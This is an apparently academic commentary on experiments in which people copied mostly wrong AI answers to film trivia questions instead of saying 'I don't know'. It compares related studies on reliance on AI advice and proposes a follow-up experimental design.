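"Abandoned" may also be the wrong word for participants who never thought of an answer. In Study 4 the AI's reply appeared together with the question. Someone who first read that the turtle was grey may not have tried to remember its colour. Someone else may have remembered a green turtle but decided that the AI was more likely to be right. Both would have typed "grey", although only the second person had an answer to abandon.

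### Changes of mind that nobody recorded

To see a change of mind, researchers need to know what a person would have answered before the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a definition of over-reliance that depends on this: the person's first answer is right, the AI's is wrong, and the person changes their answer. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance in general as a probability:

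reliance = P(final answer is the AI's, given that the AI's answer differs from the person's own)

They leave out cases where the two answers agree, because nobody can then tell whether the person followed the AI.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) uses a common two-stage format to collect the first answer. Participants answer a question on their own, see a language model's advice, and answer again. In the film experiments, this format would have shown directly who switched from "green" to "grey". If participants had also rated their confidence in their first answers, the ratings would have given some idea of which answers were guesses.

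The format makes everyone think about the question before seeing the advice, which is a drawback for this study. People who read an AI summary above their search results can skip this step, and that may be much of the reason they stop saying "I don't know".

The usual definition of over-reliance would also exclude the study's main result. Someone who first writes "I don't know" and then copies a wrong reply hasn't changed a right answer, so they don't count as over-relying. Yet in Study 4 such cases probably outnumbered those in which a right answer became wrong. A two-stage version would have to count "I don't know" as a first answer.

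Because nearly all the advice was wrong, the experiments also can't distinguish good judgment from blanket distrust. A participant who rejects everything an AI writes would do as well as one who can spot a bad reply. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* addresses this problem by comparing how often people switch to right advice with how often they switch to wrong advice. Only one or two of the 18 replies in the film experiments were acceptable, so these experiments provide very little evidence about switching to right advice. They can show that people followed bad advice, but not whether people followed it more readily than good advice.

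### Whether trusting the AI was reasonable

The tool was unreliable, so Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in judgment suspension can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But whether delegating was sensible depends on what participants had reason to believe about the tool.

Suppose that a participant with stakes has never heard of *Momo* and expects the AI to be right 75% of the time. By their own estimate, copying its reply will earn them

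0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5 cents

on average, while leaving the box blank earns nothing. So they copy. In fact the stored answers were right only 6% to 11% of the time, and copying one cost 8 to 9 cents on average. The decision turned out badly, but it was the right one for somebody with that estimate. To show that it was unreasonable, the authors would have to show that the estimate was unreasonable.

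Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, make this distinction a rule for experiments. Someone who takes an umbrella because of a forecast hasn't made a mistake just because it stays dry. Researchers should judge the decision by what the person knew at the time and by the payoffs they had been told about. An experiment can therefore show that people decide badly only if it gives them enough information to work out the best decision. The film experiments meet this standard only in part:

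| What participants needed to know | Without stakes | With stakes |
|---|---|---|
| That they could decline to answer | Yes | Yes |
| What right, wrong and missing answers were worth | No payoff to weigh | Yes |
| How often the AI was right | Not reported | Not reported |

The column without stakes matters most because the figures in the headlines come from those groups. Participants in them had no financial reason to prefer a blank to a wrong answer, so even someone who thought the AI was probably wrong lost no money by copying it. They may still have cared about being right or not making things up, but the experiment doesn't measure how much.

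Many studies have the same weakness. Hullman and colleagues examined 39 studies that drew conclusions about flaws in how people make decisions with AI help, and found that only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition. They add that such studies, if they use random assignment, can still show that AI changed people's decisions, but not that people decided badly given what they knew.

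One objection is that this standard asks too much, since people who use a chatbot at home aren't told how accurate it is on film trivia. They have to rely on their experience with AI, and it seems fair to test how well they do so. Hullman and colleagues answer that such a test also measures how well people's experience fits the cases the researchers chose. In this study, the researchers chose the cases because the AI failed on them, which would have misled someone with an accurate idea of how AI usually performs.

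The reasonable response to the AI's advice also varied between participants. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), a philosophical paper, defends a "total evidence" account, on which a person should weigh an AI's output together with their other evidence. Someone who remembers a green turtle has evidence against the reply "grey" and should hesitate, while someone who has never seen the film has little evidence against it.

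This makes the main result harder to criticise than the loss of accuracy. Most of the people who would otherwise have written "I don't know" had little evidence of their own, so it made sense for them to follow a source they thought was probably right. The participants who gave up a real memory had a better reason to resist the advice.

### What participants could have known about the AI

An estimate of 75% is close to the average confidence rating with AI in Study 2, but higher than many Americans' general opinion of AI would suggest. In a survey of 1,036 US adults for AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), only 9% felt very sure that they could rely on the facts they get from AI, including chatbots and search results. Another 49% had little or no confidence in them. In April 2025, Verasight's *How people are using AI while trust lags* asked the more useful question of how much of the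 time people can trust AI to provide correct information. Of 1,000 respondents, 51% chose "some of the time", 12% chose "none of the time", and 38% chose "most of the time" or a stronger answer.

If Prolific participants think like these respondents, only a minority would have agreed in advance with the estimate in the example. The comparison needs caution because almost two in five of Verasight's respondents said they didn't use AI for any of the listed purposes, and people who do paid online tasks may use it more. Someone who thinks of politics or health when asked about AI in general may also trust it more about a film.

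People are not good at judging whether a particular reply is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people answers from language models and asked how likely each was to be right. One experiment used short trivia questions and answers from a version of GPT-4o. If one right and one wrong answer are picked at random, a person who can't tell them apart will rate the right one higher half the time. Participants did so about 59% of the time. The model's internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 78% of the time, so they contained useful information that participants couldn't see.

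In the same project, participants who answered multiple-choice questions with a model's help chose its answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right on 33% of those questions, while the model was right on 39%, so they would have done slightly better by always copying it. The models are old, but the general problem remains that people who don't know a subject can't easily find the errors in a fluent reply about it.

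The subject of a question can also affect people's trust. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 5,151 people judged chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Medical questions made participants sceptical, whether or not the answer came with a sign of the AI's confidence or its sources, and film trivia is unlikely to have that effect.

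When Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin some answers with a warning such as "I am not sure", participants' confidence in those answers fell. The 18 stored answers in the film experiments included no such warning.

### High confidence about obscure details

The authors have a good reply to this defence of the participants. The questions were obviously about obscure details, which should have made people doubt the AI, or at least their own answers. Yet average confidence in Study 2 was 76 with AI and 30 without it.

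The polls strengthen this reply. A person who would tell a pollster that AI is right only "some of the time" has no obvious reason to be 76% sure of its answer about a turtle. If many participants had such general doubts about AI, they don't seem to have applied them to the answers they saw.

A detail that is obscure to people may not be obscure to a language model. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of how people judged a model's chances on one question after seeing it get another right or wrong. They found that people generalise in consistent ways, but that models don't always perform as people expect. Someone who has seen a chatbot name a minor actor in an old film may reasonably expect it to know the colour of the football shirts as well. It may not, because people write down cast lists more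 often than shirt colours, and few users would think of that.

Marcoccia and colleagues also argue that advice contradicting a person's tentative answer is a conflicting cue, which normally makes people less confident and more inclined to withhold an answer. In these experiments, people who received advice were more confident and withheld answers less often. The researchers take this as a sign that the fluent reply led people to stop thinking too early.

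This argument doesn't apply to participants who had no tentative answer. It is also weaker than it looks for those who had one, because they could change which answer they were rating. Take someone who is 30% sure that the turtle is green and who thinks the AI is right 75% of the time. The AI answers "grey". There are three possibilities, if the two sources are independent and never make the same mistake:

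| Who is right | Chance before comparing the answers | Chance once they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| The AI only | 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525 | 68% |
| The person only | 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075 | 10% |
| Neither | 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.175 | 23% |

The last column divides each chance by their total, 0.775, which excludes the case where both are right and so agree. The disagreement lowers the person's confidence in the AI's answer from 75% to 68%. But without the advice they would have typed "green" with a confidence of 30, and now they type "grey" with a confidence of 68. Their rating more than doubles, even though they took full account of the disagreement.

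The high ratings show that participants trusted the advice much more than it deserved, but showing that they ignored their own doubts would require ratings of both their own answers and the AI's.

### What the effect of stakes adds

The authors also reply that financial incentives made people with AI more accurate and, where they had to request advice, less likely to do so. If people can use their own judgment when motivated, those with no money at stake weren't doing the best they could with what they knew.

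Marcoccia and colleagues compare this effect with a 2000 study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in which holding people accountable for accuracy reduced their over-reliance on automated aids. Such over-reliance includes accepting a recommendation despite evidence against it. The parallel is imperfect because participants in the film survey saw no such evidence. They had only their own memories, and for some films, many of them had none.

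Still, this reply is stronger than the one about confidence. Participants with stakes consulted the AI less, which they would have had no reason to do if everyone had believed it was the best source available on every question. Some of the copying without stakes must therefore have been for convenience.

Convenience can be a reasonable motive, though. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats over-reliance as a strategic choice in which people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of being right. Participants earned the same whatever they typed, so being right brought them almost no benefit. Copying a reply about Monica's car to finish a survey is careless, but it doesn't show that the person would be careless about something important.

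The copying that continued despite the stakes needs a different explanation. Participants in Study 4 probably still copied most of the AI's replies when wrong answers cost them money, and in Study 2 stakes hardly changed the confidence of people with AI. Most of these people probably believed what they had read. Their belief was false, but the published results don't show that it was unreasonable. Telling one group how often the AI had been right on these questions would help show whether such reliance is unreasonable, because anyone who understood the figure and still copied most of the replies would be making a clear mistake.

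### The effect of having something to say

Wrong advice works well for isolating how often advice leads people to answer incorrectly instead of declining. With an accurate AI, some people would stop writing "I don't know" because they had learned the answer. That explains very little of the drop here. In Study 4 without stakes, the rate of declining fell by 33 points, but the AI group got only 7% of the questions right. Even if all of those right answers came from people who would otherwise have declined, advice led participants to give a wrong answer instead of declining on at least 26% of the questions.

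An AI answer that added almost no knowledge was enough to eliminate most "I don't know" responses. This holds whether or not trusting the AI was reasonable, and whether people copied the answer out of trust or convenience.

Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether the same happens when an AI is usually right. The results of Steyvers and colleagues suggest that it would at first, because people who can barely tell right replies from wrong ones have little reason to decline more often when the replies are right. People could learn how good the AI is over a longer series of questions if they saw the correct answer after each one. "I don't know" might then become common again among those with a bad AI and stay rare among those with a good one. Participants in this study had little chance to learn, since they answered six questions and the paper doesn't mention any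 feedback between them.

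## How other experiments vary the advice

In the film experiments, participants had either AI advice that was nearly always wrong or no advice. This comparison can show that access to an AI's answers made people say "I don't know" less often, but not whether they would have copied the same answers from a stranger or gone back to "I don't know" after finding out that the advice was bad. Other researchers have run experiments with some of the missing groups, although they generally didn't count "I don't know" as an outcome.

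### Right and wrong advice from the same assistant

In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School report three experiments and a small online repeat of the first. Together, these had 1,372 participants, who gave 9,593 answers. The questions came from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

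In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven such problems alone, and 238 could chat with an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions, randomly chosen for each problem, made the assistant give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Participants with the assistant could consult it as much as they liked or ignore it.

People working alone got 45.8% of the problems right. Those with the assistant got 71.0% right when its advice was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on only about 53% of the problems. When they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. So they could tell good advice from bad to some extent, perhaps because anyone can check an answer to the bat-and-ball problem by adding up the prices.

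Testing both right and wrong advice also shows how accurate an AI has to be to help. Right advice raised accuracy by 25.2 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 14.3, so an assistant that was right 36% of the time (14.3 / (25.2 + 14.3)) would have left accuracy unchanged, if people had used it in the same way. The actual assistant was right about half the time, so average accuracy with it was about 51%, higher than people achieved alone.

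Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Across their experiments, people who consulted the assistant when it was wrong followed it 73% of the time, rejected it and found the right answer 20% of the time, and rejected it but still got the problem wrong 7% of the time. Shaw and Nave count everyone who followed the wrong answer as surrendering. That would include someone who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing, so the 73% doesn't measure how little people thought about the advice.

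Here are the two designs side by side, with figures for participants who were not paid for accuracy:

| | Shaw and Nave, first experiment | Marcoccia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Seven reasoning problems | Six visual details in films |
| Advice | Right or wrong at random | Nearly always wrong |
| Form of advice | A chat of any length | One reply |
| Consulted when optional | 53% of questions | 88% to 91% (Studies 2 and 3) |
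| Right without AI | 46% | 27% to 28% |
| Right with wrong advice | 32% | 7% to 11% |
| Confidence without and with AI | 65 and 77 | 30 and 76 (Study 2) |
| "I don't know" | Not measured | Main outcome |

How much people thought they knew probably explains part of the difference in how often they asked. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites earlier research in which people who were confident in their knowledge were less inclined to ask an AI. The reasoning problems bring to mind an answer that feels right, but someone who hasn't seen the film has no such answer to a question about Monica's car.

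Confidence with AI was almost the same in the two studies, although it started from very different levels. People with an AI may mostly report how much they trust it, regardless of what they would have known without it. The similarity could also be a coincidence, because Shaw and Nave asked for one overall rating at the end and half the advice in their study was right. That rating did not clearly fall as participants received more wrong answers. In the third experiment, which asked for a rating after every answer, confidence was about the same whether the assistant had been right or wrong.

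The third experiment also tested rewards. Half of its 450 participants earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each right answer. They also learned immediately whether they had been right.

| | No rewards or feedback | Rewards and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right without AI (one problem each) | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Right with right advice | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Right with wrong advice | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Rejected wrong advice after asking for it | 20.0% | 42.3% |

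People rejected bad advice twice as often, which resembles the effect of stakes in the film experiments. But their accuracy without AI also rose considerably, and the gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice barely narrowed, from 38 points to 36. People seem mainly to have worked harder on every problem. They can solve the bat-and-ball problem by thinking harder, but they can't work out the colour of a turtle they have never seen. That may be why stakes didn't change baseline accuracy in two of the three film experiments that used them.

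Because money and feedback came together, the experiment can't separate their effects. Participants also lost nothing for a wrong answer, so they had no financial reason to write "I don't know".

Including correct replies in the film survey would show whether people decline to answer more often after an incorrect reply than after a correct one. If they declined equally rarely after both, they would be answering because they had received a reply, with no sign that they had noticed whether it was correct.

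### Telling people when the AI was wrong

Participants in the film experiments never learned that the advice was bad. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens when people find out. Their participants first answered 30 two-option questions, half of them about physics, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer.

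In the first four conversations, the AI was always right, right half the time or always wrong. The fifth was about a question on which the participant had been unsure, and the AI always argued against their original answer. The researchers recorded how often people switched to the AI's side. The 123 students in the first experiment saw the correct answer after each conversation, but the 128 in the second did not.

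| The AI's first four answers | Switched, with feedback | Switched, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 95% | 90% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% |
| All wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did the AI no harm. With feedback, people trusted it less, but most still switched. Some of them might have switched anyway, because they had been so unsure. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of this as

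(1 − *c*) / 2

where *c* is the person's original confidence, from 0 to 1. Someone with no confidence at all would switch half the time and someone who was certain never would. The average came to about 40%, so even the AI with four known errors persuaded more people than chance would explain. The instructions had also warned participants that the adviser might not always be correct.

The third experiment, with 420 students, made persuasion harder. Each student's final question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the AI argued for the wrong answer. Some students talked with the AI, while others saw only a one-line hint that presented the wrong answer as correct. The table shows how many switched to the wrong answer.

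| | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

Once again, the AI's record mattered only to people who had feedback. The small differences in the rows without feedback could easily be chance.

The researchers conclude that trust in an AI starts high, falls when people see errors, and rises little when they see successes. The first two experiments fit this conclusion well, but the third fits it less well, since an AI that had always been right persuaded 67% of students who had feedback and only 38% of those who didn't. With about 50 students in each group, that difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so seeing the AI proved right probably did build trust.

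For the film study, these results suggest that a longer survey wouldn't have helped participants unless it told them the correct answers. They also suggest that careful thought would have helped participants who felt sure of an answer more than those who knew nothing about a film such as *Momo*. In the first conversation of Jones and colleagues' first two experiments, which covered a question the student felt sure about, the AI won 84% of disagreements when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. On the questions students felt least sure about, it won no more often when it was right.

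The students had to choose one of two answers, so those who stopped trusting the AI could only go back to their own choice. In the film study, participants with no answer of their own could go back to "I don't know". Showing the correct answer after each film question would reveal how many participants go back to "I don't know", and after how many AI errors.

### The same answers from a person

Marcoccia and colleagues write about the effect of AI advice, but they had no group that received advice from any other source. Advice from a stranger, a film fan or a printed guide might have suppressed "I don't know" answers just as much.

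Several experiments suggest that AI has more influence than people do. In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues replaced the AI with another participant in some conversations. The first time the adviser disagreed with them, people switched to an AI's answer 83% of the time and to a human's 50% of the time. But the human advisers often had to defend an answer they hadn't chosen, on questions they found difficult, and the AI's messages were about four times as long. The AI's advantage may therefore come from better arguments rather than people's attitude to machines. Participants weren't told which kind of adviser they had, although nearly all of those with an AI guessed correctly.

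Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) found a similar result for financial advice. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, they asked people to choose between two imaginary index funds, one of which was always the better deal. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of right choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. Human advisers, who had a financial incentive to persuade, also moved people towards the fund they promoted, but significantly less. Participants earned more if they chose well, according to the University of Bayreuth (2026), so they had a reason to resist bad advice.

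*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports three paid experiments with 1,176 people. Participants followed investment recommendations from ChatGPT more often than those from a financial professional, but most chose the professional when they could pick their adviser.

Advice doesn't always change behavior, though. Cheung (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had participants discuss a charitable donation with an AI, discuss it with another person, or have no discussion. Participants rated the AI as more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three groups. A donation depends on what a person values, which most people know better than an adviser does. When they answer a question about a film they haven't seen, they have much less knowledge of their own to weigh against the advice.

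None of these comparisons would show whether the source of the advice mattered in the film study, because the human and AI advisers also wrote different things. Since the film study's answers are stored, researchers could easily run a cleaner test by showing the same 18 replies to two groups, attributing them to an AI in one and to a previous participant in the other. Human advisers changed many people's minds in the experiments above, so the replies would probably reduce "I don't know" answers considerably under either label.

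### Answers that come with doubts or sources

The stored answers were brief and certain, with no links. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) compares 18 studies of how people respond to AI errors. Many of those studies varied how the AI presented its answers.

Kim and colleagues gave people an AI system to help with factual questions and varied whether its answers came with explanations and sources. Sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers. Explanations made them more likely to rely on an answer, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to ask a follow-up question. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete. The stored reply about Agatha's hair included an explanation of this kind, that finger waves were popular in the 1930s,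 but gave no way to check it.

General warnings seem to have little effect on how often people take AI advice. Kıyak and colleagues showed some medical students the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. These students took its advice on diagnoses about as often as students who saw no notice. On this evidence, a routine warning in the film survey would not have changed the results much.

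More specific signals work better. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Cabitza reports an experiment in which 184 people solved logic puzzles with an AI that displayed confidence scores. People made more accurate decisions when the scores matched how often the AI was right. Equally accurate scores for the stored film answers would have been very low, and few people would knowingly bet money on an answer with such a low score.

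Adding doubt to the film replies would also help separate the two explanations for the missing "I don't know" answers. If people answer because they believe the AI, a reply that begins "I'm not sure, but" should lower their confidence and lead many of them to say "I don't know" again. If having a ready-made answer makes people more willing to respond, they should keep answering even when they doubt what they type. Current evidence doesn't show which explanation is right because, as Blanchard and colleagues point out, nearly all the studies measured reliance on the AI and few measured whether people doubted or checked it.

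### An answer recorded before the advice

Confidence was much higher with AI in the film experiments, but an experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld, of Ivey Business School in Canada, seems to show the opposite. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes the procedure. Each of 440 participants had a short conversation with another player, decided how much money to give that player, and predicted how much the player would give them. Participants rated their confidence in this prediction, saw what they took to be an AI's estimate, and then made a final prediction and rated their confidence again. The researchers always set the estimate above or below the participant's first prediction.

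Participants' confidence fell after they received the advice, and it fell most among those who rejected the advice. Among participants whose confidence was a good guide to their accuracy, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of those with high confidence.

The results differ partly because the ratings measure different things. Soleimanof and Neufeld followed the same person from a first answer to a second. Marcoccia and colleagues compared people who had advice with people who didn't, and many of those with advice were rating an answer they had taken from the AI. People who keep their own answer after an AI contradicts it ought to feel less sure, while those who switch to the AI's answer may feel surer. The film average combines both groups, and it rose because most people copied the AI.

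Jones and colleagues, who also recorded a first answer, found that confidence could rise or fall. On final questions that students had been unsure about, average confidence rose from 21% to 76% after a conversation with an AI that disagreed with them. On final questions they had been sure about, it fell from 95% to 81% after a conversation or a hint. Part of each change would have happened without any advice, because the researchers picked questions with extreme confidence ratings, and people tend to give less extreme ratings the second time. This effect could explain the whole fall but not the whole rise, because confidence ended well above the average of about 64% for all questions.

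The subject may matter too, because participants in the money game had just talked to the person whose behavior they were predicting and so had a reason to think they knew more than the AI. The experiment also had no group that made two predictions without advice, so some of the fall in confidence could come from being asked to think again.

### A follow-up experiment

One experiment could include all of these comparisons. It would use twelve film questions, each with one right and one wrong stored answer of similar style and length. It would randomly select which of the two a participant saw.

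There would be eight groups. Two would get no advice, and one of these would answer every question twice. A standard AI group would see a stored answer with each question and no other information. Each of the other five groups would differ from the standard group in one way:

- The survey attributes the answers to a previous participant.
- Every answer begins with "I'm not sure, but".
- The instructions state that the AI is right on half of the questions.
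- The survey shows the correct answer after each question.
- Participants answer, or decline, before they see the AI's answer and then again afterwards.

Everyone would gain 10 cents for a right answer, lose 30 for a wrong one and get nothing for declining, so answering would pay only for people more than 75% sure. They would start with a $3.60 bonus, enough to cover twelve wrong answers.

The main outcome would again be how often people decline to answer, with blanks and nonsense counted separately from written admissions of ignorance. The researchers would also record whether each answer was right, whether it matched the advice, whether the participant had seen the film and whether they left the survey window. After the last question, participants would reread the advice and rate how likely each reply had seemed when they first read it. Ratings at the end rely on memory, but they can't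 encourage guessing during the survey, as the ratings in Study 2 probably did. Only the two groups that answer twice would rate their confidence during the survey, before and after the second look.

| Comparison | Possible result | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong advice in the standard group | People decline equally rarely after both | They can't tell good replies from bad ones |
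| Previous participant or AI | No difference | A written answer is enough, whoever supplied it |
| | People decline less often with the AI | Part of the effect is special to AI |
| Doubtful or plain wording | Ratings fall and people decline more | They had answered because they believed the AI |
| | Ratings fall but people still answer | A ready-made answer lowers their threshold |
| Told the AI's accuracy or not | Most people still copy | They are making a clear mistake |
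| Correct answers shown or not | People decline more as the survey goes on | They had trusted the AI too much and can learn |
| First answer recorded or not | People decline more | Thinking before seeing the advice protects them |

Telling people how often the AI is right gives a clear standard for judging their choices. Someone who knows nothing about the film and has read that the AI is right half the time would lose an average of 10 cents by copying it (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30). That choice can't be defended as sensible trust, whereas in the original study it can.

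The group that answers twice with advice would show directly how many right answers people give up and how many "I don't know" responses they replace with false answers. Comparing this group's confidence ratings with those of the group that answers twice without advice would show how much of any change in confidence comes from the AI.

The test statistics for Study 4 imply that, when people had AI, the share of questions they declined had a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. At that level, detecting a 5-point difference between two groups with 90% power takes about 240 people per group. The larger penalty would probably make people differ more, so 300 per group would be safer. That makes 2,400 people across eight groups, about 700 fewer than took part in the five film experiments.
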